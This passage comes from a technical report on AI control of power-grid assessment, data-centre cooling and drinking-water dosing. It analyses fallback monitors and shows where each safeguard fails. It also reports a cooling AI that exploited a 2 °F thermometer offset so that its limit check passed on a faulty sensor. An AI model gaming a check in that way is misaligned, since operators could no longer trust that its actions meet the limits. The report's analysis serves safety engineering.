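Once the estimator has calculated the grid's current state, contingency analysis simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time and calculates what the rest would have to carry. The grid must survive the loss of any single element, a rule engineers call N-1.

If two parallel lines are each rated at 100 MW and each carry 60 MW, both are 40 MW below their limit. But if one fails, the other must carry 120 MW, which is 20 MW too much. To stay within limits after losing either line, the pair can carry only 100 MW in total, or 50 MW each.

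In a larger grid, the flow from a failed line spreads over several others. If $f_k$ is the flow on the line that fails and $d_{\ell k}$ is the share of it that shifts to line $\ell$, then the rule for every pair of lines is

$$f_\ell + d_{\ell k}\, f_k \le F_\ell$$

where $F_\ell$ is the limit of line $\ell$. In the two-line example, $d_{\ell k} = 1$. If a third route took a quarter of the diverted power, the surviving line would carry 60 + 45 = 105 MW, which is still too much.

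The limit $F_\ell$ is often an emergency rating, which is a higher load that the line can carry for a set period. If the two lines could each carry 125 MW for half an hour, 60 MW on each would be acceptable, provided that if one failed, operators could bring the other back to 100 MW in that time. FirstEnergy had little of this margin because the normal and emergency ratings were the same for three of the four 345 kV lines that failed. It had also based many of its ratings on a cooling wind of 1.9 metres a second, but the wind in parts of the Akron area that afternoon was 0.6 metres a second or less.

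An N-1 check would have exposed the danger in Ohio well before any line was overloaded. After Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05, every other main line was still within its normal rating, but losing Hanna–Juniper would have pushed another line past its emergency limit. Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes later, and the load on Star–South Canton jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%.

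Comparing the flows proposed by an AI recommendation with the line ratings is therefore not enough. If an AI recommendation would raise the transfer on the two example lines from 90 to 110 MW, each line would carry 55 MW, well within its rating, but the proposal would still break the rule.

### The deadlines now in force

The top priority of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was to make compliance with the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the official standards body in July 2006, according to a later FERC order on control-room tools. The most relevant standards here are those with the prefix TOP, which apply to companies that operate transmission lines, and IRO, which apply to reliability coordinators.

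| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TOP-001-6, R12 | Never exceed an interconnection reliability operating limit for longer than its time limit, $T_v$ |
| TOP-001-6, R13 | Make sure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes |
| TOP-001-6, R14 | Start a prepared plan when monitoring or an assessment finds a limit exceeded |
| TOP-001-6, R9 | Report planned outages of monitoring and assessment tools, and unplanned ones of 30 minutes or more |
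| TOP-010-1(i) | Judge and flag the quality of data and analysis, and monitor the alarm system |
| IRO-008-3 and IRO-018-1(i) | Coordinators' duties on assessments and on the quality of data and analysis |

An interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) is a limit that, if exceeded, could make the grid unstable, split it or start cascading outages. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) leaves $T_v$, the maximum time an IROL may be exceeded, to be set for each limit, and NERC's glossary caps it at 30 minutes.

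The current version of TOP-001 took effect on 1 April 2024, according to the compliance company Certrec, and IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for NERC Reliability Standards and NPCC Criteria* gives the same date for Ontario. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a set of slides from the Texas regional reliability body, lists no replacement for any standard in the table as of 27 August 2026. TOP-003-7, a new version of the related standard on what data operators must collect, took effect on 1 October 2026, and another version follows in April 2029.

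Waiting up to 30 minutes for the next assessment can use up most of a 30-minute $T_v$, because $T_v$ starts when the limit is exceeded, not when someone finds out. If that happens at 10:01 and the next assessment comes at 10:30, only one minute is left. The operator's screen can show the problem within seconds if the limit is a flow across a few metered lines. But if finding the problem takes a contingency analysis, a utility that assesses the grid only as often as the standard requires may find it too late. MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes, even in 2003.

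A 30-minute deadline does not guarantee safety either. In 2003, FirstEnergy already had to get its system back within limits in 30 minutes, but the Hanna–Juniper line failed before that time was up.

### Checking the data, the analysis and the alarms

TOP-010-1(i) comes closest to the output validation this report covers. Its data rules cover readings that are out of range, were not updated in time, or were entered by hand to replace a measurement. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives colour codes and quality flags as ways to mark such readings for operators. A time check would probably have caught a dead data link, but it could miss a gauge like Buncefield's if the gauge kept sending its frozen value with a new time stamp.

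The rule on alarms covers the kind of failure FirstEnergy had. It requires operators to have a monitor, such as a "heartbeat" signal, that keeps working when the alarm program stalls.

Each operator must write down how it judges the quality of the analysis itself, provide a way to show that quality, and say what happens when it is poor. NERC suggests watching whether the state estimator has solved, how long ago it last solved, and how far the flows at each substation are out of balance. For contingency analysis, operators can count the cases the program failed to solve. They must also apply such criteria to backup tools.

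The standard requires that control room operators be shown the quality of the data, but not the quality of the analysis. NERC explains that support staff sometimes monitor the results of the analysis instead. This division of work is reasonable as long as the support staff tell the operators about problems. At FirstEnergy in 2003, support staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the control room.

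When the usual tools fail, an operator has to complete the assessment another way. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), which presents a joint review with FERC, recommends deciding in advance when to switch methods, for instance after 10 or 15 minutes, and practising the switch. On the day of the blackout, MISO had no good contingency result between 13:07 and 15:41. Under today's rule, it would have missed five half-hourly assessments in a row unless it had used another method.

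### A learned model under the same rules

TOP-010-1(i) does not forbid a utility from replacing its contingency analysis with a neural network that predicts the line flows after each possible failure. The utility would still have to flag stale inputs and set criteria for the quality of the analysis, and the time since the last result would mean the same as before.

A trained network would remove the most useful warning sign, though, because it always returns an answer, while a conventional program solves equations step by step and may fail to reach one. Given MISO's wrong list of lines, the network could have produced a full set of plausible flows, and engineers would have had no error message to prompt them to look for the missing line.

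Checking the balance at each substation would still help if the neural network predicts every flow. In the two-line example, a prediction of 85 MW on the surviving line leaves 35 of the 120 MW unaccounted for. This check is impossible if the network outputs only "secure" or "not secure", because there are no flows to add up. In either case, meters cannot confirm the prediction, because the failure has not happened.

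The grid is also most likely to be in an unfamiliar state when the analysis matters most. By 15:05 in Ohio, three large generating units and a main line were out of service. A conventional program applies the same equations to that combination as to any other, but a neural network may never have been trained on anything like it.

A reasonable argument for using neural networks is that conventional tools also fail under stress, as MISO's did, and a neural network that answers in milliseconds could test far more combinations of failures in the same half-hour. One compromise is to have the neural network select the dangerous cases and the conventional program calculate them. This protects against false alarms but not against dangerous cases that the neural network misses. If it sends only 50 of 5,000 possible failures to the conventional program, the other 4,950 are never calculated, so a dangerous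 one among them would not be reported as a violation or as an unsolved case.

Random checks can find such omissions, but slowly. If the conventional program also calculates 100 of the omitted cases, chosen at random, in each assessment, it has a 2% chance of including any particular one. Over a day of half-hourly assessments, the chance rises to 62%. Random checks are therefore good enough for deciding whether to keep using the network, but far too slow to meet a 30-minute limit.

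The wording of the standards leaves two other gaps. The duty to report tool outages applies only when a tool has stopped, so it misses a tool that keeps running but gives wrong results. The rule on analysis quality applies only to analysis "used in" a real-time assessment. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes that assessment as a human judgement based on the state estimator, the contingency analysis and other information. An AI recommendation on which generator to turn down might count as part of that information, or as advice on what to do after the assessment, which the rule would not cover. The operating limits apply in either case, so an operator who exceeds an IROL by following bad advice must still end the exceedance within $T_v$.

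Even where the rule applies, the operator chooses the criteria. A utility could write that the network's output is good if all inputs are fresh and the program ran in the last five minutes. Meeting those criteria would show that the software is running, but almost nothing about whether its predictions are right. A better criterion would be the share of dangerous failures the network missed when the utility compared it with the conventional program, counted separately for days when major lines were out.

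### What NERC and grid operators are doing about AI

NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. PJM, which described its own trials that month in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sees enormous potential in the technology but expects it to take time. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is more optimistic. It writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can give its control-room staff real-time recommendations and help them decide faster in critical moments. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also hopes that AI can relieve operators who have too much data to take in. MISO's operators could have used such help in 2003. They received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but they had to look up which line each breaker belonged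 to, and they missed the alarms.

NERC's new standards work deals with AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes three draft standards for "computational loads" (data centres and similar sites that draw large amounts of power). Coyne reports that FERC wants standards on these loads by 31 December 2026. Neither presentation mentions a project on AI tools in control rooms.

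The most closely related event on NERC's calendar was an October 2026 conference on errors in control-room models, followed by a workshop with a panel on how companies develop their real-time assessment tools. For now, a utility that wants to use a neural network in its assessments has to work out for itself what counts as a good result.

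## Google's autonomous data-centre cooling

Google let software adjust the cooling equipment itself in several of its data centres, whereas the software in grid control rooms mostly informs people, who then decide. Cooling takes about 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Less cooling saves money, but too little overheats the servers.

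### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient cooling settings, which staff vetted and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, an AI system was controlling the cooling directly under the operators' supervision.

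When Google let the AI control the cooling directly instead of only advising operators, people no longer checked each action. Google added automatic checks and limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some savings. It planned to widen that range later. A good record in the narrow range would then be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in the newly permitted conditions.

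Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Because the comparison was with past performance, changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain.

### One control cycle

The system went through the same steps every five minutes:

1. The cloud software collected a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
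2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions that would break a safety constraint or whose effects were too uncertain.
4. It chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked the action against its own constraints.
6. If the action passed, the local system carried it out.

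Gamble and Gao do not explain how the software measured uncertainty. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method from a later system with a similar core algorithm. They trained ten neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting values and the data in a different order. If the ten disagree about an action, its effect is uncertain. An action passes only if

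$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for a quantity such as temperature, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and $u$ is the limit. The factor $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution, and the team used 1. Suppose the limit is 27 °C and the average prediction is 26.5 °C. With a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the sum is 26.8 °C and the action passes. With 0.8 °C it is 27.3 °C, and the software discards the action.

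The filter misses errors that all ten networks share. If a thermometer has read 1 °C too low for a year, every network has learned from the same wrong readings, and the ten may agree closely. The system also scored up to 100,000 candidate actions in each cycle, and picking the one with the lowest predicted energy use from so many favours actions whose use the networks happen to underestimate. Luo and colleagues countered this by also penalising uncertain energy predictions. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, the system instead favoured uncertain actions to gather new data, although the filter on temperatures and other limits still applied.

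The local check in step 5 helps because it does not rely on the cloud software that chose the action. If technicians have taken a chiller (a machine that cools water) out of service and the cloud software has no record of this, the local system can refuse a command to start the chiller. But checking settings against fixed limits cannot show that a permitted setting will overheat the room 20 minutes later. Two checks that use the same faulty thermometer can also both approve a bad action.

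### What the safeguards can catch

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but describe most of them in only one line each. This table lists ways each safeguard could fail, based on how it works rather than on incidents at Google.

| Safeguard | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | An action in conditions that the training data barely cover | An error that all the networks share |
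| Two-layer verification, including limits set by operators | An action outside the limits, even if one of the two checks fails | A wrong limit, or a permitted action with a harmful effect |
| Continuous monitoring | A violation that the networks did not predict | A violation that no sensor measures |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | An AI system that has broken a constraint | Harm that occurs before the switch takes effect |
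| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost link that leaves the plant on old commands | A working link that carries wrong data |
| Conventional rules as a backup | A missing or rejected AI output | Broken equipment, which the rules cannot use either |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes to the equipment during the switch | Overheating during a slow transfer |
| Human override | A problem that staff recognise and the software does not | A problem that looks normal or develops too fast |

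Good decisions that look strange make it harder for operators to know when to override the AI. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the AI used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Overriding that setting because it was unusual would have made the plant less efficient. Staff therefore need a measurable reason to intervene, such as a rising temperature.

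### The trial at two commercial sites

Luo and colleagues tested their system with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The two sites were a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The AI chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps in use, and the existing controllers applied them.

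At each site, control of the plant alternated between the AI and Trane's conventional rules, usually a day at a time, over three months. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, especially because preparations for the trial had already improved the conventional rules. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes the trial as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

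The limits were difficult to write down because facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. They and the team settled on 59 limits for the AI's actions and 24 for measured conditions such as temperature. The software could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but it had to rely on predictions to keep conditions within theirs. Conditions sometimes went outside their limits under both the AI and the conventional rules, partly because the team had set some of those limits too tightly.

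Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. For example, a plant might require at least two pumps to run but cap the water flow below what two pumps deliver. In such cases, the AI handed control back to the conventional rules. The conventional rules also sometimes took actions that the AI's limits forbade, and the team worked with Trane to relax those limits. Relaxing a limit is reasonable if an engineer has confirmed that it protects nothing, but a limit that blocks a cheaper action may be there for a good reason.

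The early models could predict energy use accurately from the weather and load alone while barely responding to the actions they were supposed to compare. This was a serious fault, and ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal it. The conventional rules had kept many settings constant, so the old data contained little about what happened when they changed. The team therefore changed one setting at a time in the model and checked whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. At a cooling load of about 700 kW, for instance, two chillers should use more energy than one, but at 2,800 kW they should use less. These tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model, and the team accepted a larger average error in models that passed them. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes building such knowledge into the model, so that a greater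 heat load can never reduce the predicted cooling power.

Stuck sensors also caused problems, as did sensors that used different units from the limits. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main pipe's thermometer read 45 °F, its limit. This saves energy if the pipe's thermometer is right. If it reads 2 °F too low, the water is actually at 47 °F, but the limit check still passes because it uses the same thermometer.

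### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

AI-controlled cooling is becoming more common, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another site can achieve. The best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics have faulted this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

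Zhan and colleagues ran a more recent test in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let the AI control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. The team reported savings of 14 to 21% over more than 2,000 hours, with no breaches of the 25 °C limit for the air supplied to the servers.

The savings figure needs some care because it covers the air-cooling units but not the chillers that supply their cold water, and the AI tended to save fan power by opening the water valves slightly further. The highest savings, 20 and 21%, also come from comparing one to two days in autumn with parts of two days in May.

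During training, Zhan and colleagues discouraged overheating with a penalty proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the limit. The logarithm is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above it. Such a penalty does not forbid overheating, so a large enough energy saving can outweigh it. Their controller nevertheless stayed within a stricter 22 °C limit on a small test system, while two other learned controllers used less energy but overheated. Correcting unsafe actions after the model proposes them may be safer. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a system that first learned to imitate existing control, and then had its unsafe actions corrected, had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties.

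*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that tests each proposed action in a digital twin, a model of the plant kept up to date with live sensor data, before the action is carried out. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe one, and an expert can review the result. The reported saving of 4.09% comes from the twin, not the real plant. The AI was trained in the same twin that checks it, so if the twin underestimates the temperature in one corner of the room, the AI can learn to undercool that corner and the check will not catch the error. The twin predicted average return-air temperature to within about 1%, but the average can be accurate even when the twin misses one hot rack.

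Other developers test in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, describes testing first in simulation, then with real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", in which the AI receives live data but the software only logs its decisions. Shadow mode can reveal bad sensor data and absurd commands without risk. Like a test on recorded data, it cannot show how the plant would respond to those decisions, so the final stage has to be a gradual introduction like the one in China.

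Some large companies are still testing AI cooling. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a trial of predictive cooling control starting in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of operators who trust AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

### Energy savings and rare failures

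Energy savings are not evidence about rare failures, because a saving is an average over thousands of mostly ordinary hours. Two controllers could both save 13%, even if one of them would overheat the servers whenever a certain sensor got stuck on a hot day.

A record without violations is more relevant, but 2,000 hours is short. If a fault caused overheating once every ten years on average, an operator would have a 98% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. Even if it caused overheating every 28 days on average, the chance of seeing none would be 5%. To show with 95% confidence that overheating happens less than once in ten years, an operator would need about 30 years of operation without a case. Thirty similar rooms could provide that evidence in one year, but only if their conditions varied as much as one room's would over 30 years.

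Luo and colleagues ran their trial mainly in the months between hot and cool weather. The AI saved less energy when the weather was hot and the load high, probably because the equipment was already close to its maximum capacity. Those conditions also leave the least spare cooling to correct a mistake.

Operators can see rare failures sooner by freezing a sensor reading, cutting the link to the cloud or stopping a pump on test equipment, and then measuring how hot the room gets. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system fails safely. They recommend the Simplex architecture, a backup arrangement meant to keep the plant safe even when the model is wrong.

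### Switching while the plant can still recover

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the plant from its current state.

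Suppose the air entering the servers must not exceed 27 °C. The AI chooses a bad setting, and the temperature rises by 0.2 °C a minute. The conventional controller needs 6 minutes to stop the rise, because the fans have to speed up and colder water has to arrive. The latest safe switching temperature is then

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\,t_f = 27 - 0.2 \times 6 = 25.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

where $r$ is the rate of rise and $t_f$ the time the fallback needs. A monitor that waited until 27 °C would let the air reach 28.2 °C. This matters for Google's design because Gamble and Gao describe an automatic switch when the AI "does violate" the safety constraints. That works if the operators set the constraint at 25.8 °C or lower, but not if they set it at the physical limit. Gamble and Gao do not give the values.

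A real system has further delays and errors, which add up:

| Added to the calculation | Latest switching temperature |
|---|---|
| Fallback needs 6 minutes | 25.8 °C |
| Monitor reads the temperature only every 5 minutes | 24.8 °C |
| Thermometer may read 0.3 °C too low | 24.5 °C |
| Smooth transfer takes another 4 minutes | 23.7 °C |

If the room normally runs at 24 °C, the AI could never stay in control under the last of these thresholds. If the monitor read the temperature every 30 seconds, the threshold would rise to 24.6 °C, and the AI could still make its decisions every five minutes.

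The calculation should use the fastest rise in temperature the operator expects. At 0.5 °C a minute, even the simplest version gives a switching temperature of 24 °C. Alternatively, the monitor can measure the rate and switch when the projected temperature, $T + r\,t_f$, reaches the limit. At 25 °C, a rise of 0.1 °C a minute gives a projection of 25.6 °C and the AI stays in control, while a rise of 0.4 °C a minute gives 27.4 °C and the monitor switches. But an error of 0.1 °C a minute in the measured rate shifts the projection by 0.6 °C.

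The operator also has to decide when the AI may take over again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently. Their version lets the AI return. If the AI returned as soon as the room had cooled, it might choose the same bad setting again, and the equipment would keep switching back and forth. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this risk by requiring Trane to turn the AI back on by hand after a manual shutdown.

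Simplex needs a dependable monitor and fallback, but it does not require proof that the AI is safe. Engineers traditionally certify both the monitor and the fallback in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof for the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks provably kept F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

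Fallback rules can also go out of date. If a data centre runs on AI for two years and replaces several chillers in that time, its old rules may no longer suit the plant. Regularly running the plant on those rules would reveal this before an emergency. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the conventional rules ran the plant roughly every other day, so the trial kept testing them.

### Fallbacks in other infrastructure

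Data-centre cooling suits this approach well. Temperatures usually change over minutes, thermometers measure them directly, and extra cooling is a safe response to most mistakes. An unnecessary switch wastes little besides electricity, so the operator can set the threshold cautiously.

If a process changes too quickly, there may be no workable threshold for switching to the fallback. The air in Zhang and colleagues' data centre has to stay between 18 and 27 °C. If the temperature rose by 2 °C a minute and the fallback still needed 6 minutes, the switch would have to happen at 15 °C, which is below that range. The fastest rise this fallback could handle is 1.5 °C a minute, and only if the room started at 18 °C.

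Fast systems can still use Simplex if their fallback is fast enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The same kind of calculation, in metres instead of degrees, gives the stopping distance of Or's warehouse robot.

Some processes have no conventional controller that is safe in every state. Switching from the AI to the basic controllers would not have kept Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant running in its most dangerous scenarios. Shutting down can be an acceptable fallback for a chemical plant but is much less acceptable for a power grid.

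In northern Ohio in 2003, an automatic monitor could have cut off customers within seconds to save the Sammis–Star line, but every false alarm would have caused a local blackout. A grid operator therefore cannot rely on a very cautious threshold, as a data centre can, and needs a much more accurate monitor.

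## Machine-learning control of drinking-water treatment

A bad chemical dose at a waterworks may take hours to show its effect, compared with minutes for a bad cooling setting in a data centre, and by then thousands of cubic metres of water have received it. Some South Korean waterworks nevertheless let software set the doses. The main example is the Hwaseong plant near Seoul, which belongs to state-owned K-water and can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day.

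The two most important chemicals in drinking-water treatment are a coagulant and chlorine. River water carries clay and other particles that are too fine to sink, and most of them have a negative charge, so they repel each other. The coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, neutralises the charge so that the particles clump together and settle in large basins. Filters catch most of the rest, and chlorine kills or disables the remaining microbes.

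Operators measure cloudiness, or turbidity, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much can do the same, because the particles become positively charged and repel each other again. An operator therefore cannot tell from a high turbidity reading whether to raise or lower the dose.

### How Hwaseong sets a dose

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that operators used to choose the coagulant dose from laboratory tests and reference tables, which took more than 30 minutes after a sudden change in the water. Software now reads the turbidity, pH, temperature and electrical conductivity of the incoming water and assigns it to one of ten classes, such as "heavy rainfall" or "excessive algae". A model for that class predicts the dose, and the control system applies it. The software repeats its analysis every one to five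 minutes.

The University of Seoul's *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, a slide deck about Hwaseong, gives a turbidity target of 0.5 NTU for water leaving the settling basins. In the slides, an ordinary feedback controller holds chlorine in the treated water at 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Shin lists the chlorine dose among the AI's outputs, so K-water may have changed the chlorine control later.

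This is closed-loop use because nobody approves each dose. According to the University of Seoul slides, operators can step in when necessary. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) reports that visitors from Tokyo's waterworks found human involvement in the dose rates "minimal". Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, praises the system for removing reliance on manual intervention during crises such as storms. But storms are also when the water is most likely to differ from the model's training data.

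Neither Shin nor the University of Seoul slides give a maximum dose, a limit on how fast the dose may change, or a condition for handing control back to the operators. Hwaseong may well have all three, since they are common in dosing systems, but outsiders cannot judge them.

The slides do describe one check on the inputs, a filter that smooths the readings and removes sudden spikes. Engineers can set how long a change must last before the filter accepts it. A longer setting blocks more false readings but delays the response to a real storm, because the storm's first few minutes look like a spike. At any setting, the filter would not catch errors that build up slowly as a sensor gets dirty.

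### Savings and imitation

K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports that chemical costs fell by more than 4%. The University of Seoul slides put this saving at about 10 million won (roughly $7,200) a year at Hwaseong. Blue Dot Network reports a 14% reduction in chemical use but gives no baseline.

In the University of Seoul slides, the models have an $R^2$ (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of between 0.90 and 0.99 on test data for each class of water and each of two coagulants. This measures how closely the models reproduce past doses, not whether those doses were right. Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most machine-learning systems for dosing learn from human judgements, which vary from one operator to another. A model that has learned an operator's habit of overdosing can therefore still score well.

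K-water's research institute has also tested models on old records. Hyung (2024), in *정수처리공정에서의 빅데이터와 활용방안* ("Big data in water treatment and how to use it"), compared four kinds at an unnamed plant. The best model's dose differed from the actual dose by 0.30 mg/L on average, or about 2%. Over nearly four months of records, it would have used 383,919 kg of coagulant, 0.6% less than the 386,300 kg actually used. Like any test on old records, this one cannot show how clear the water would have been with the model's doses.

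### Three hours of water

Hwaseong treats about 10,800 cubic metres an hour at full capacity. Suppose the water takes three hours to pass through mixing and settling. If the software halves the coagulant dose by mistake, about 32,500 cubic metres will have received the wrong dose before the turbidity meter after the basins detects any effect. Correcting the dose doesn't fix the water already in the basins, so the filters have to handle it, or the operators have to divert it or stop the plant.

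The delay also makes it risky to correct the dose using measurements at the outlet. A program that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 36 decisions before the first one affects those measurements. If it raised the dose by 1% each time because the water was still cloudy, the dose would be 43% higher by then. If too much coagulant had caused the cloudiness, these increases would make it worse.

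*GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tests machine-learning predictions at a Canadian drinking-water plant. It notes that dosing changes the pressure on the filters within 30 minutes, but that overdosing can make the filters less efficient over months. A dose that passes every turbidity check that day can therefore still do harm.

One response is to predict the dose from the incoming water and use measurements at the outlet only to correct it. *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025) combines this prediction and correction with an expert system, a set of rules written in advance. Engineers can inspect the rules, but their quality depends on how well the engineers understood the unusual cases.

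### Checking a dose before the water settles

**Dose bounds.** Hyung's error figures imply a typical dose of around 14 mg/L. If storms can require 40 mg/L, an allowed range of 5 to 40 mg/L would block absurd doses but would pass 14 mg/L in a storm that needs 30. The plant could set a separate range for each class of water, say 20 to 40 mg/L in heavy rain, but this works only if the water is classified correctly. If a faulty turbidity meter makes storm water look normal, the software picks the wrong dose and checks it against the wrong range.

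**Rate-of-change limits.** Limiting dose changes to 1 mg/L per five-minute decision would give staff time to notice a bad command. But raising the dose from 14 to 30 mg/L would take 80 minutes, which may be longer than the manual method takes. The controller could allow a larger step only when a second instrument confirms that the incoming water has changed.

A mass balance checks whether the plant delivered the coagulant dose that the software chose, but it cannot show whether that dose was right. At full flow, a dose of 14 mg/L uses about 152 kg of coagulant an hour. If the storage tank loses only 76 kg in that hour, the water is getting 7 mg/L, perhaps because a pump is partly blocked.

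In a jar test, a technician fills several beakers with the incoming water, adds a different dose to each, stirs them, lets them settle and compares the results. *Coagulant dosage prediction in the water treatment process* (Tochio, Nascimento and Lautenschlager, 2023) describes the method as too slow to follow abrupt changes, but it still reveals a bad dose sooner than the basins do. If a test takes an hour, it can expose the error after about 10,800 cubic metres of water instead of 32,500. Because it uses the actual water, it also accounts for substances that the model's sensors do not measure.

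Operators can check a model's coagulant dose with sensors that the model doesn't use. The team at Hwaseong considered 26 inputs, including algae, organic carbon and alkalinity, but chose only four, so a rise in dissolved organic matter may require more coagulant without changing the model's inputs much. Shi, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Determination of coagulant dosages for process control using online UV-vis spectra*, estimated the dose from how raw water absorbs ultraviolet and visible light, which varies with its organic matter. An operator could compare that estimate with the model's dose, or measure the charge on the particles just after dosing. Malvern Panalytical's *Real-time data enables spot-on coagulant dosing* describes an instrument for measuring this charge, developed with the British utility Severn Trent, but the company sells the instrument and so isn't an independent source.

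A second model can estimate the result of a dose immediately. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a system by J. Kim and colleagues that predicts both the dose and the turbidity after settling, with a target below 1.0 NTU. The plant could reject a dose if the predicted turbidity is above that limit. But both predictions use the same eight measurements, so one bad reading can make both the dose and the check wrong.

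### Oldsmar and the value of a simple bound

A disputed event at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, which involved no AI, shows what a fixed bound can do. On 5 February 2021, an operator saw an unknown remote user raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, according to *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021). Waterworks add small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but it is also used in drain cleaner. Good Morning America reported that the setting went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 for a few minutes before staff restored it.

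Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time, later called the incident a "non-event" and thought the employee praised for catching it had probably caused it by mistake, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). Braithwaite also said the FBI had concluded the attack didn't happen. The FBI was more cautious in its own statement, saying it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident (FOX 13, *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*).

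A limit of 200 parts per million would have rejected the new setting whether it came from an intruder, an employee or a model. The limit must be stored where the person or program choosing the setpoint cannot change it, such as in a separately protected controller. The plant can also use a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount. Neither measure would prevent an unsuitable setting of 190 parts per million.

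Oldsmar also had pH alarms. Braithwaite said in 2021 that they would have alerted staff in time, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Investigators estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system. The operator reversed the change almost at once, so the incident did not test the alarms.

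### Enough chlorine for long enough

Chlorine needs time to work, so a correct concentration is not sufficient. Engineers multiply the concentration $C$ at the end of the contact tank by the effective contact time $T$:

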